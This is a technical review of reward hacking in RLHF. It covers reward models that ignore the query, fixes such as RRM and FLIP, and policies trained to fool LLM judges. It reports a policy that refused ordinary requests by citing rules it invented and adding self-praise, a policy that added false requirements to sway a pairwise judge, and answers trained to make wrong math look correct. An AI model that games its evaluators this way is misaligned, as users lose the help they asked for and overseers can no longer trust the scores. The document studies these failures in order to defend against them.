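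The reward model from the earlier example scored the ten-minute answer 2 points higher regardless of the query. The labeler chose that answer for the hard-boiled query, so the prompt-free gap for that comparison is +2. The reward model already ranks this pair correctly without using the query, and training on it would mainly strengthen the model's general preference for ten minutes. For the runny-yolk query, the gap is −2. To rank this pair correctly, the reward model must either use the query or lose that general preference, and either change would be an improvement. The method therefore trains on the runny-yolk comparison and puts the other back.

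The cutoff for a small gap changes during training. To set it, Mao and colleagues split the gaps in each batch into two clusters and smooth the boundary between them over recent batches. A pair whose gap is above the cutoff can go back into the pool only a limited number of times, after which the method drops it or starts a new pass over the data. The method doesn't require a second model, but the reward model has to score each pair under many prompts to find its gap.

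On the dataset where 80 percent of the chosen answers were longer, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 50.6 to 55.8 percent. On the dataset with altered copies, whose prompts included a request for a very long or very short response, accuracy rose from 46.4 to 51.6 percent, just short of the 52.0 percent reached by training without the copies. Mao and colleagues explain that their method favored the original comparisons because the copies were easier to learn. The gain therefore seems to come more from limiting the copies' effect on the reward model than from teaching the model to follow requests about length.

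They also trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons from the collection Liu and colleagues used. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 72 percent accuracy with ordinary training, 77 with RRM and 82 with their method. To test the effect on a policy, they trained another set of reward models on SHP, a smaller public dataset. When each of these picked the best of 32 answers, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8 percent with ordinary training, 41.1 with RRM and 44.7 with their method. For policies trained with DPO, their method's lead over RRM shrank to 1.1 points (40.6 percent against 39.5), which is about the size of the variation between runs.

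Selection can use only the exceptions already in the data. If one comparison in five favors the shorter answer, the method can find those comparisons and rely on them. But if every chosen answer has some trait and no rejected answer does, no comparison shows that the trait can be wrong, and the policy can still use it everywhere.

### Recovering the query from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, begin with the idea that an answer that serves its query should reveal what the query was. They train a decoder that reads an answer and predicts the query's embedding, a vector that a language model computes to represent the query. The input to the decoder is a summary $u(y)$ of the answer, consisting of the 192 most active features that a sparse autoencoder finds in it. (A sparse autoencoder is a network that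 breaks hidden states into many separate features, few of them active at once.) The decoder is a linear map, and its squared error is

$$s(x,y) = \lVert L\,u(y) + b - e(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $e(x)$ is the query's true embedding and training sets $L$ and $b$. A low error means that the answer points clearly to its query.

The decoder was trained on 20,000 queries with four answers each, three of them from different language models. The four answers mostly share the content that the query asked for, so differences in style tend to average out. Lu and colleagues tested this on 300 answers that another model had rewritten to be longer or more flattering. The original had a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7 percent of cases, compared with 79.3 percent for a decoder trained on one answer per query.

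Asked to separate the labeler's chosen answer from the rejected one, however, the decoder was right 48.7 percent of the time, no better than a coin. The error therefore measures padding and flattery but almost nothing else that makes people prefer one on-topic answer to another. Lu and colleagues regard this as a virtue, since the labels already supply that information. They combine the two in the loss

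$$-\log \sigma\big(r_c - r_r + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big),$$

where $c$ marks the chosen answer, $r$ as a subscript marks the rejected one, and $k$ sets the strength of the added term. If the chosen answer has the lower error, the added term is negative and the reward model must widen its own lead to compensate. With an added term of −1, it needs a lead of 2.6 points to bring the loss down to the 0.18 that a lead of 1.6 would otherwise give. After training, the score behaves roughly like an ordinary score minus $k$ times the error, and the decoder is no longer necessary.

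With a 9-billion-parameter model, overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2 to 86.8 percent, compared with 85.9 for RRM. With a 2-billion-parameter model, it rose from 72.5 to 74.5 percent, below RRM's 75.5. The tests on rewritten answers measure more directly whether the model uses the query. Given an already padded answer and a longer, also padded version that drifts off topic, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model favored the on-topic answer exactly half the time. The new model did so 64.2 percent of the time, a clear improvement, though it still favored the off-topic answer in more than a third of cases. The preference for length nearly vanished, with the new model scoring a shortened answer above its lengthened version in 48.0 percent of cases, up from 24.6.

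This approach has a problem with refusals, because a polite refusal reveals less about a dangerous request than compliance does and so has a higher error. Lu and colleagues switch the added term off when the chosen answer's error exceeds the other's by too much, but safety accuracy still fell, from 89.7 to 88.2 percent in the larger model and from 83.2 to 79.1 percent in the smaller. They also warn that an on-topic answer can have a low error and still be false. Simply repeating the query in the answer should also lower the decoder's error, but their rewrites vary length, flattery and drift, not repetition.

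*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into a part used to compute the score and a part meant to hold traits such as length and flattery. It trains the second part to carry no information about the reward.

### How consistent the gains are

RRM has become the method to beat, so four groups have measured it. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent, with averages that count its four parts equally. (The overall figures for Lu and colleagues above weight the parts by size.)

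| Group | Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Group's own newer method | Safety, ordinary and RRM | Reasoning, ordinary and RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9B | 80.6 | 84.2 | | 78.5, 83.9 | 94.6, 90.6 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9B | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 77.5, 74.7 | 85.9, 87.3 |
| Mao and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | 72 | 77 | 82 | 67, 75 | 78, 82 |
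| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9B | 83.1 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 89.7, 81.0 | 82.9, 91.4 |

All four groups find that RRM raises the average score, by between 1.3 and 5 points, but they disagree about which categories improve. Safety improves in two of the tests and falls in the other two, by almost 9 points in one of them. Reasoning falls only in the test by RRM's inventors. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the groups used different training data and Lu and colleagues had to adapt the ties to a different kind of reward model. Each newer method outperforms RRM in a test run by its own inventors. Testing the three newer methods against one another would be more informative.

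Higher accuracy is also weak evidence that a reward model uses the query, because a smaller bias toward length would raise it too. And it doesn't show how well a reward model will hold up under optimization, as Baldo and colleagues found when they retrained theirs. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a reward-hacking one, and finds severe failures on particular kinds of trick. Its remedy is to edit the weights of the reward model's head to remove the component that responds to features associated with known tricks. This needs no retraining, but someone has to supply examples of the tricks first.

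### Rewarding a good guess at the instruction

The evaluators so far receive the query and the answer together. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, hide the query. Their method, FLIP, shows a small language model only the answer and asks for the single instruction that would most plausibly have produced it. If $x'$ is the guess, the reward is its word overlap with the real query:

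$$r(x,y) = F_1(x,x') = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the guess's words that occur in the real query and $R$ is the share of the real query's words that occur in the guess. The calculation ignores capitals, punctuation and articles.

Suppose the real query is "How do I boil an egg so that the yolk stays runny?", which has ten words if articles aren't counted. From the six-minute answer, the model might predict "How do I boil an egg with a runny yolk?" Seven of its eight counted words match the real query, so the reward is 0.78. From the ten-minute answer, it might predict "How do I make a hard boiled egg?" Only four of seven match, so the reward is 0.47. The margin is much smaller in an example from Wang and colleagues, where the query is a request for reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. An answer that gives those reasons gets a reward of 0.341, and one about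 changes in American public opinion gets 0.318.

They tested FLIP with 13 language models of at most 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench in which the evaluator must pick the best of four answers. Random guessing scores 25 percent. The table compares FLIP with the same models acting as LLM judges, using whichever of three judging methods did best on each part of the benchmark. The Focus part tests whether an evaluator can recognize a good answer that stays on topic.

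| Part of RewardBench 2 | FLIP | Best judge | FLIP, valid outputs only | Best judge, valid outputs only | Trained reward model, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 59.6 | 27.3 | 61.3 | 40.8 | 79.5 |
| Factuality | 27.9 | 20.0 | 30.7 | 29.7 | 58.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 23.3 | 18.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 40.0 |
| Math | 27.2 | 21.2 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 71.6 |

The judges fall below chance on three parts because Wang and colleagues count a tie or an unreadable verdict as an error. They justify this on the grounds that a training run can't use such a verdict. But without those cases, FLIP's advantage nearly disappears everywhere except on Focus, where it remains large. We would expect this from a method that measures whether the answer belongs to the query, because a false answer to the right question often leads to the right guess of the query. The last column shows that a tiny reward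 model trained on 26 million comparisons does much better on every part, though those scores come from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses slightly different scoring rules. FLIP's main attraction is that it needs no comparisons.

FLIP also works as a training reward. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 12,000 real user queries, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the evaluator. The policy's average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 with FLIP, and to 63.5 when the same small model acted as a judge.

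The obvious way to cheat is to restate the instruction in the answer, so that the evaluator can copy its guess from the text. In one of two tests of this, Wang and colleagues inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into one of the rejected answers. FLIP's accuracy fell but stayed above that of the judges, which were tested with inserted commands to give the answer the highest score. This is only mildly reassuring, because FLIP started from a higher accuracy and nobody was searching for the most effective wording.

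Their second test measured how often the trained policy's answers to a separate set of instructions repeated the prompt. The table shows the results in percent.

| Kind of repetition | Before training | After training with FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, word for word | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Part of the prompt, word for word | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Paraphrase of the prompt | 34.3 | 35.3 |

Repetition did not become more common during training, even though the run had no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. This result is more convincing because the policy already restated its prompt often before training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the policy already produces, and here it had many chances to reinforce restatement if that raised the reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that restatement raises the reward little because the evaluator infers the instruction from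 the whole answer instead of copying a sentence. Still, this was one policy in one fairly short run, and a line written specifically to tell the evaluator what the instruction was might raise the reward more than the policy's ordinary restatements did.

Word overlap is a poor reward without the guessing step. Wang and colleagues tried $F_1(x,y)$, the overlap between the query and the answer, which gives a perfect score to a copy of the query. As the number of candidate answers grew from 1 to 16, the quality of the selected answer on a set of everyday requests fell from 30.0 to 24.7, while with FLIP it rose to 31.5. FLIP handles refusals poorly, because a detailed answer to a dangerous request makes the request easy to guess and so earns a high reward. Wang and colleagues therefore left out the safety part of the benchmark. They suggest reversing the reward on dangerous queries, which would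 require knowing beforehand which queries are dangerous.

### What a changed query is worth

When a reward model uses the query well, the policy has less to gain from a trick that works whatever the query is, but more to gain from changing what the evaluator takes the query to be. In the egg example, suppose the policy has written the ten-minute answer for someone who wanted a runny yolk. The table shows this answer's lead over the six-minute answer under each of the two reward models.

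| Reward model | Lead under the real query (runny) | Lead if the evaluator takes the query to be "hard-boiled" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underuses the query | +1 | +3 | 2 |
| Uses the query | −2 | +2 | 4 |

The reward model that underuses the query scores the wrong answer above the right one even when the policy does nothing to disguise it. The better reward model scores the wrong answer lower unless it misinterprets the query, but a misinterpretation then raises the policy's reward by twice as much as it would with the first model. If a reward model ignored the query altogether, misinterpreting it would not raise the reward at all.

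An answer can more easily make an evaluator misread the query when the evaluator reads the two together, as most reward models and LLM judges do. FLIP guards against this by using ordinary code to compare the guessed query with the stored one, so the policy can change the guess but not the query it has to match. RRM and CROME train reward models on answers to the wrong question, but neither deliberately builds answers that misstate the request and then respond well to the misstated version.

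## Answers that redefine the request for the judge

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes an ideal LLM judge as one that bases its verdict only on how well each answer follows the instruction. But a real judge reads the instruction and the answers as one text, so a sentence in an answer can change how the judge interprets the instruction, and therefore the standard it judges by.

Suppose the judge in effect assigns a probability $p(q \mid x, y)$ to each request $q$ that the user might have made, given the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$. If $u(q,y)$ measures how well the answer serves request $q$, the score is

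$$r(x,y) = \sum_q p(q \mid x,y)\, u(q,y).$$

The policy can raise this score by serving the real request better, or by writing something that shifts the probability toward a request its answer already serves. The second method wouldn't work if the judge used $p(q \mid x)$, which doesn't depend on the answer.

In the egg example, the better reward model scored the ten-minute answer 2 points below the six-minute answer for a runny yolk and 2 points above it for a hard-boiled egg. Suppose a judge has the same preferences, and a line in the ten-minute answer implies that the user asked for hard-boiled eggs. If the judge believes this with probability $w$, the ten-minute answer's expected lead is $2w - 2(1-w) = 4w - 2$. The wrong answer wins when $w$ exceeds one half, even though its advice hasn't changed.

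Judges have good reason to consider such lines, because many queries are ambiguous and a helpful answer often explains how the question was interpreted. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash graded answers against a reference. A manual check of 30 verdicts found one error, on the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference treated this as asking who played the girl in the 2003 film. The model said it was taking the question in another, more obvious sense and answered that correctly, so the judge accepted the answer. A real user could have noticed the misunderstanding and asked again.

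A correct refusal may also cite a rule that the judge was not given. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a typical judge receives the query and the answer, and perhaps a rubric or a model solution, but a deployed judge may not receive the system prompt or the operator's policy. Without them, it can't check whether the cited rule exists.

Judges also make mistakes when an answer does not redefine the request. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that some judges accept an empty opening phrase as a correct solution, and Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that training can increase how often a judge accepts plausible wrong answers.

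### Training against judges that reason

The clearest evidence that a policy can learn to redefine the request comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, a different group from the inventors of RRM. They tested whether judges that reason before scoring train better policies than judges that score immediately. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights and visible reasoning. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they used those scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

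The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores, a step called distillation. They then practiced with GRPO, earning a reward of

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

for a score of $\hat{s}$ when the gold judge's score was $s$. A judge that was off by three points still earned 0.89. Liu and colleagues report that this second stage mainly taught the judges to finish in the right format.

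They then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO on about 117,000 other prompts, for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed ordinary reward hacking. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. A larger judge generally delayed the fall and raised the peak. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, Liu and colleagues tried KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and none prevented the decline.

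With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising along with the training scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak for this, and gold scores fell again, though less severely. In an experiment that relies on a gold judge, rising gold scores normally mean that the answers are improving. Liu and colleagues found the cause of the rise by reading the answers.

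### What the policies had learned

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests. It claimed that each request broke a platform rule, which it had invented to fit that request, and then declared its refusal correct. It also imitated the end of the answer so that its self-praise seemed to come from another source. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 answers and found that the policy used this strategy consistently.

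One user had asked for an essay of at least 350 words about which habits to change to succeed. In its reasoning, the gold judge treated the essay as against the rules, called the refusal correct, and gave it 9 out of 9. The refusal was useless to a user who wanted an essay, but the invented rule against essays made it count as the right answer.

Gao and colleagues did not expect this kind of manipulation from the models of 2022. A policy with 8 billion parameters manipulated a gold judge with about 120 billion, even though it had trained only against a small imitation of that judge.

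Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with a *pairwise* judge, which compares two answers instead of scoring each one separately. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. This policy did attempt the task, but it also restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met and that a competing answer written for the real request would fail. A false requirement can therefore raise one answer and lower the other in the same comparison. When a judge scores answers separately, the policy can't lower a competitor's score, which may explain why the two policies learned different tricks.

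GPT-4.1 tended to treat these extra requirements as the user's own. In the published example, the user wanted a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. Under the judging instructions, GPT-4.1 had to write its own answer before assessing the other two. Its draft already followed the policy's invented format and contained the policy's script. GPT-4.1 then listed the invented requirements as the user's and marked down the competing answer, from OpenAI's o3-mini, for not meeting them.

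### Whether the judges misread the request

The policies combined several tricks, which Liu and colleagues didn't test separately. The self-praise may have swayed the judges, the false ending may have disguised who was speaking, or the gold judge may have favored refusals too much. The gold judge's written reasoning suggests that it accepted the invented rule, but a model's stated reasons are not always what produced its verdict.

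The draft by GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence because the judge wrote its own answer in a format the user never requested. It must have taken the format requirements from the policy's text. Self-praise might lead a judge to prefer an answer, but it wouldn't explain the format of the judge's own draft. However, this is a single example, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often it happens.

To test whether the gold judge was grading a different request when it scored the refusals, researchers could have it rescore them with only the invented rule deleted, and then with only the self-praise deleted. If it was, deleting the rule should lower the score far more than deleting the self-praise. Researchers could also ask the judge, after it has seen the answer, what the user requested.

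### Scores on a public benchmark

The tricks also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark on which none of the judges or policies had trained. It has 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, mostly about software and mathematics. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model (Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the hard prompts). The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won. The benchmark's standard version corrects the score for style, such as length and formatting, and the table gives scores with and without this correction.

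| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative writing, uncorrected | Hard prompts, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 80.8 |
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama policy, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 | 85.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 61.9 |

The policy trained with the pairwise judge scored about as high as o3, then one of the strongest models available, and far above GPT-4.1, which did the judging. Without the style correction, the policy won nearly every comparison.

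The policy that had learned to refuse was trained with a *pointwise* judge, which scored answers one at a time. It did much better on creative writing than on hard prompts, possibly because the judging instructions differ. For hard prompts, GPT-4.1 must write its own answer before judging, and a refusal looks poor next to a worked solution. The creative-writing instructions don't require this draft. This explanation is a guess, since the baselines and the kinds of task also differ.

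Writing a draft didn't protect GPT-4.1 from the added requirements, because both answers were already in its input when it wrote the draft. A judge could instead write its draft, or a list of what the user asked for, in a separate call that contains only the query, though Liu and colleagues didn't try this.

The policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not learn to exploit the benchmark as well as the Llama policy did. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to differences between the starting models.

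### Why a static test didn't predict the outcome

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100 so that perfect agreement is 100 and chance is 0. The table compares these figures with how the policies' gold scores changed.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores during policy training |
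|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement led to ordinary reward hacking, while a distilled judge with lower agreement produced rising gold scores. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges had opposite outcomes, although their agreement differed by less than a point. The agreement figures also did not indicate that the rising scores would come from useless answers.

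The test answers came from the same data as the judges' training examples. Models that had never trained against these judges wrote the answers, which would therefore rarely, if ever, contain a rule invented to justify refusing the user's request. Agreement on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how a judge handles answers that a policy has adapted to it.

Distillation probably explains why the gold scores kept rising. A small judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses, including a tendency to accept rules cited in the answer. A policy that exploits one of these weaknesses in the small judge also exploits it in the gold judge. Without distillation, the small judges seem to have had weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, and tricks that worked on them lowered the gold score. But inherited weaknesses can't be the whole explanation, because the tricks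 also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judges.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) at first seem to have found the opposite in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories, using a form of DPO that collects new comparisons as the policy changes. On a fixed test, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly. But the direct judges produced better policies, as rated by the gold judge, in seven of eight matched settings. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501, while the one trained with the direct judge peaked at 961.

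The gold judges may explain the difference. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that gave its verdict without reasoning, so their reasoning judges had no gold reasoning to imitate. Those judges learned from verdicts alone, much like the judges without distillation at Meta and Yale, which also led to reward hacking. In both experiments, the highest gold scores came from policies trained against judges that had learned by imitation to produce the same kind of output as the gold judge. We would expect this if a policy's gold score depends partly on how many weaknesses the training judge and the gold judge share. The experiments also differed in tasks and training algorithms, so other explanations are possible.

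A judge can also reach the right verdict on an ordinary pair for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges whose accuracies on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. A policy trained with each judge earned steadily rising rewards, but one policy kept improving and the other collapsed. Gemini 3 Pro checked each judge's reasons against reference reasons that it had also written. On one benchmark, the reasons behind correct verdicts failed this check 40 percent of the time for the judge whose policy improved and 59 percent of the time for the other.

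On that benchmark, gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge at Meta and Yale, had a failure rate of 37.9 percent. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on had a rate of 11.7 percent, so stronger judges may be harder to mislead. However, the check measures agreement with Gemini as much as sound reasoning, and none of the test items contained a redefined request.

How often the policy produces a trick also matters. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied the rate at which a policy produces a trick by the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 1 percent of answers and succeeds 60 percent of the time is rewarded about 1.5 times per step. One that appears in only 0.1 percent of answers but succeeds 90 percent of the time is rewarded about 0.2 times per step. Testing the judge alone would make the rarer trick look more dangerous.

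In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues taught a small policy 14 simple tricks at different rates and trained it on math problems with seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in twelve of the runs. The trick with the highest product took hold first in all twelve, while the trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Tricks with a higher product took hold earlier, roughly in proportion, so rare tricks needed more steps.

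This would fit the delay of 700 to 1,000 steps seen at Meta and Yale. Chat models already refuse some requests, but they seldom invent a rule against an ordinary one, so the full strategy would at first have appeared too rarely to affect the average score. Measuring how often it appeared early in training would test this, but Liu and colleagues didn't do so.

The refusals are also a reason to be cautious about gold judges. If a policy exploits a weakness that the gold judge shares with the training judge, the gold score won't show the problem, and someone has to read the answers to find it.

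### Changed instructions and rubrics

Liu and colleagues had seen manipulative answers in preliminary runs and tried to guard against them from the start. They marked where each answer began and ended, and told their judges to treat any answer crafted to get a high score as very poor. When the policy succeeded anyway, they changed the wording, format and structure of the gold judge's instructions, added rules against this particular trick, and put rules in the system message, which models learn to prioritize. The gold judge still didn't detect the trick, even though OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-120b to resist instructions planted in the text it processes.

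An instruction to penalize manipulation helps only if the judge recognizes manipulation. In the essay example, the gold judge considered whether the answer was adversarial and concluded that it wasn't. That conclusion would be reasonable if the rule against essays were real, because the answer would then be an honest refusal. The judge needed to know which rules applied to the policy. Liu and colleagues don't list the instructions they tried, so it is unclear whether any of them told the judge that no such rule existed.

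The policy had also trained under the old instructions and had no chance to adapt to the new ones, which makes the new instructions' failure more striking. Even if they had worked, that wouldn't have shown that the fix would last, because further training might have produced a version of the trick that got past them.

In the rubric experiment, which addressed a different problem, the gold judge wrote a separate rubric for each query. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge used these rubrics both in its own training and when scoring the policy. The rubrics raised agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9 for a judge without fine-tuning, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 for the fine-tuned judge. Policies trained with the fine-tuned judge still showed ordinary reward hacking.

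Liu and colleagues report no run that combined rubrics with a reasoning judge, so we can't tell from this result whether rubrics prevent a policy from redefining the request. In principle they could help, because the criteria are written before the answer. For example, a refusal would fail a criterion that requires the essay to discuss particular habits. But the judge still reads the rubric alongside the answer, and it could wrongly conclude from an invented rule that the criteria no longer apply. An ordinary program could compare the judge's verdict on each criterion with a fixed list. This could prevent the answer from adding criteria, but the answer could still mislead the judge about a criterion already on the list.

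Liu and colleagues conclude that judges will probably have to change during training, for example through adversarial training, updated instructions and rubrics, or several judges. Baldo and colleagues' evolving penalties are one such method, but their published runs did not test it on this failure. The language model that proposes the penalties also receives the prompts and answers together, so an invented rule might mislead it too. But unlike a judge that receives a single answer, it receives answers to several prompts at once and could detect that the policy was refusing all of them.

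### Limiting how training changes the policy's processing of the prompt

Another approach constrains the policy instead of changing the judge. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (ICML 2026) introduces *prompt KL regularization*, which discourages changes in how the policy processes the prompt. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, it doesn't constrain the probabilities of the policy's answers.

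A language model predicts the next token at every position in its input, including positions inside the prompt. During ordinary use nobody needs the predictions for the prompt, because its text is already there. But they come from the same hidden states that the model later uses to write its answer. If training changes how the model represents the task, those predictions are likely to change too. The method therefore adds to the training loss a term of the form

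$$\lambda \sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the prompt up to position $t$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On three reward-hacking tasks, standard training produced hack rates of up to 100 percent, and training with the penalty kept them under 3 percent. Accuracy on the real task stayed the same or improved, and the reward itself didn't change. Two further experiments support the explanation that the prompt's representation matters. Adding a vector to the model's hidden states (activation steering) gave better combinations of low hacking and high accuracy when applied to the prompt than to the answer. Moving the prompt's hidden states from one model to another could transfer hacking or reduce it.

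The reported results don't include a test on answers that redefine the request for an LLM judge, and there is reason to doubt that the method would work there. The misreading happens in the judge, and the penalty doesn't restrict what the policy writes, so a policy could represent the user's request exactly as it did before training and still misstate it in the answer. But the Llama policy, which repeatedly refused requests, may have learned to do so by representing ordinary prompts as forbidden ones, and the penalty would make that harder. Repeating the Meta and Yale run with this penalty would show whether it helps, provided that someone counts the refusals instead of relying on the gold score.

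## Judges that take their standard from the answer

A judge that interprets a request correctly but hasn't worked out the right answer may take one from the response it is grading. Consider the query "A café opens four trays of 30 eggs each day and breaks six eggs a day. How many eggs does it cook in five days?" The right answer is 570. Suppose the policy writes that five days of 120 eggs make 600, and that subtracting the six broken ones leaves 594. The steps are clear and the arithmetic is correct, so a judge that hasn't solved the problem itself may well accept 594.

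Invented requirements change what a judge takes the request to be. Here the request stays the same and the answer changes what the judge takes the solution to be. Let $p(a \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the judge in effect gives to $a$ as the correct solution after reading the answer $y$. If $a(y)$ is the conclusion that $y$ reaches, the score is

$$r(x,y) = p\big(a(y) \mid x, y\big).$$

As with a redefined request, the policy can raise this score without improving its answer, here by making its own conclusion more believable.

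Early LLM judges already had this weakness. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 could solve an elementary math problem when asked separately, yet misjudged answers to it. In 20 judgments on ten math questions, it called a wrong answer correct 14 times, even though nobody had optimized those answers to fool it. Asking it to reason step by step reduced these errors to 6, and giving it a reference answer reduced them to 3.

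### A hidden check on self-play

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured what happens when a policy optimizes against such a judge. In each round of self-play, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and graded its own answers without seeing the solutions. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected.

Meanwhile, a program compared the policy's final answers on 1,319 test problems with the known solutions. Zhou calls this check a *hidden anchor*. Zhou did not give its results to the judge or use them in training, so the policy could not learn to satisfy it.

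The model, judging its own answers, approved 72% of them at first and 94% by the end, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the answers on a subset of 128 problems, to test whether the model, which was its own judge, had just become more lenient. The original judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65 to 89 percent, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were cleanly laid out but arithmetically wrong, and they were shorter on average after training, so padding doesn't explain the increase. In a control run that rewarded matching the known solution, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy did not widen, and accuracy rose by three points.

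### How large the gap can get

Let $A$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). The pass rate is $At + (1-A)f$, so it exceeds accuracy by

$$(1-A)f - A(1-t) \;\le\; 1-A.$$

Before training, $A$ was 0.209, $t$ was 0.964 and $f$ was 0.651. Out of 1,000 problems, the judge would accept 201 of the 209 right answers and 515 of the 791 wrong ones, for a pass rate of 0.716 and a gap of 0.507. Training raised the gap to 0.735, close to the ceiling of 0.791 that it would reach if every answer passed. The table gives the results for four settings.

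| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, no written reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B model, no written reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B model, with reasoning, related problems | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B model, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

In this basic form the bound can't fail, because no pass rate exceeds 100 percent, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. The useful finding is how much of the available room the training used, which was more than 90 percent in the first two rows.

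Accuracy was so low in those rows because Zhou made the policy answer without reasoning first, to leave room for errors. When it can reason, a 4-billion-parameter model gets most of these problems right, and the gap is small. The danger is greatest on problems the policy usually gets wrong, which are also where developers most need a reliable training signal.

### Other judges accept the same errors

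If the policy had found a quirk of one judge, a different judge should have caught the errors. Zhou had other models regrade the policy's answers. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each model accepted in the run Zhou describes in most detail.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
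| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

After training, the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. If the three judges had made mistakes independently, all three would have accepted 47 percent of the wrong answers. All three judges newly accepted 255 wrong answers after training, and for 117 of these, none of the judges had accepted the earlier answer to the same problem.

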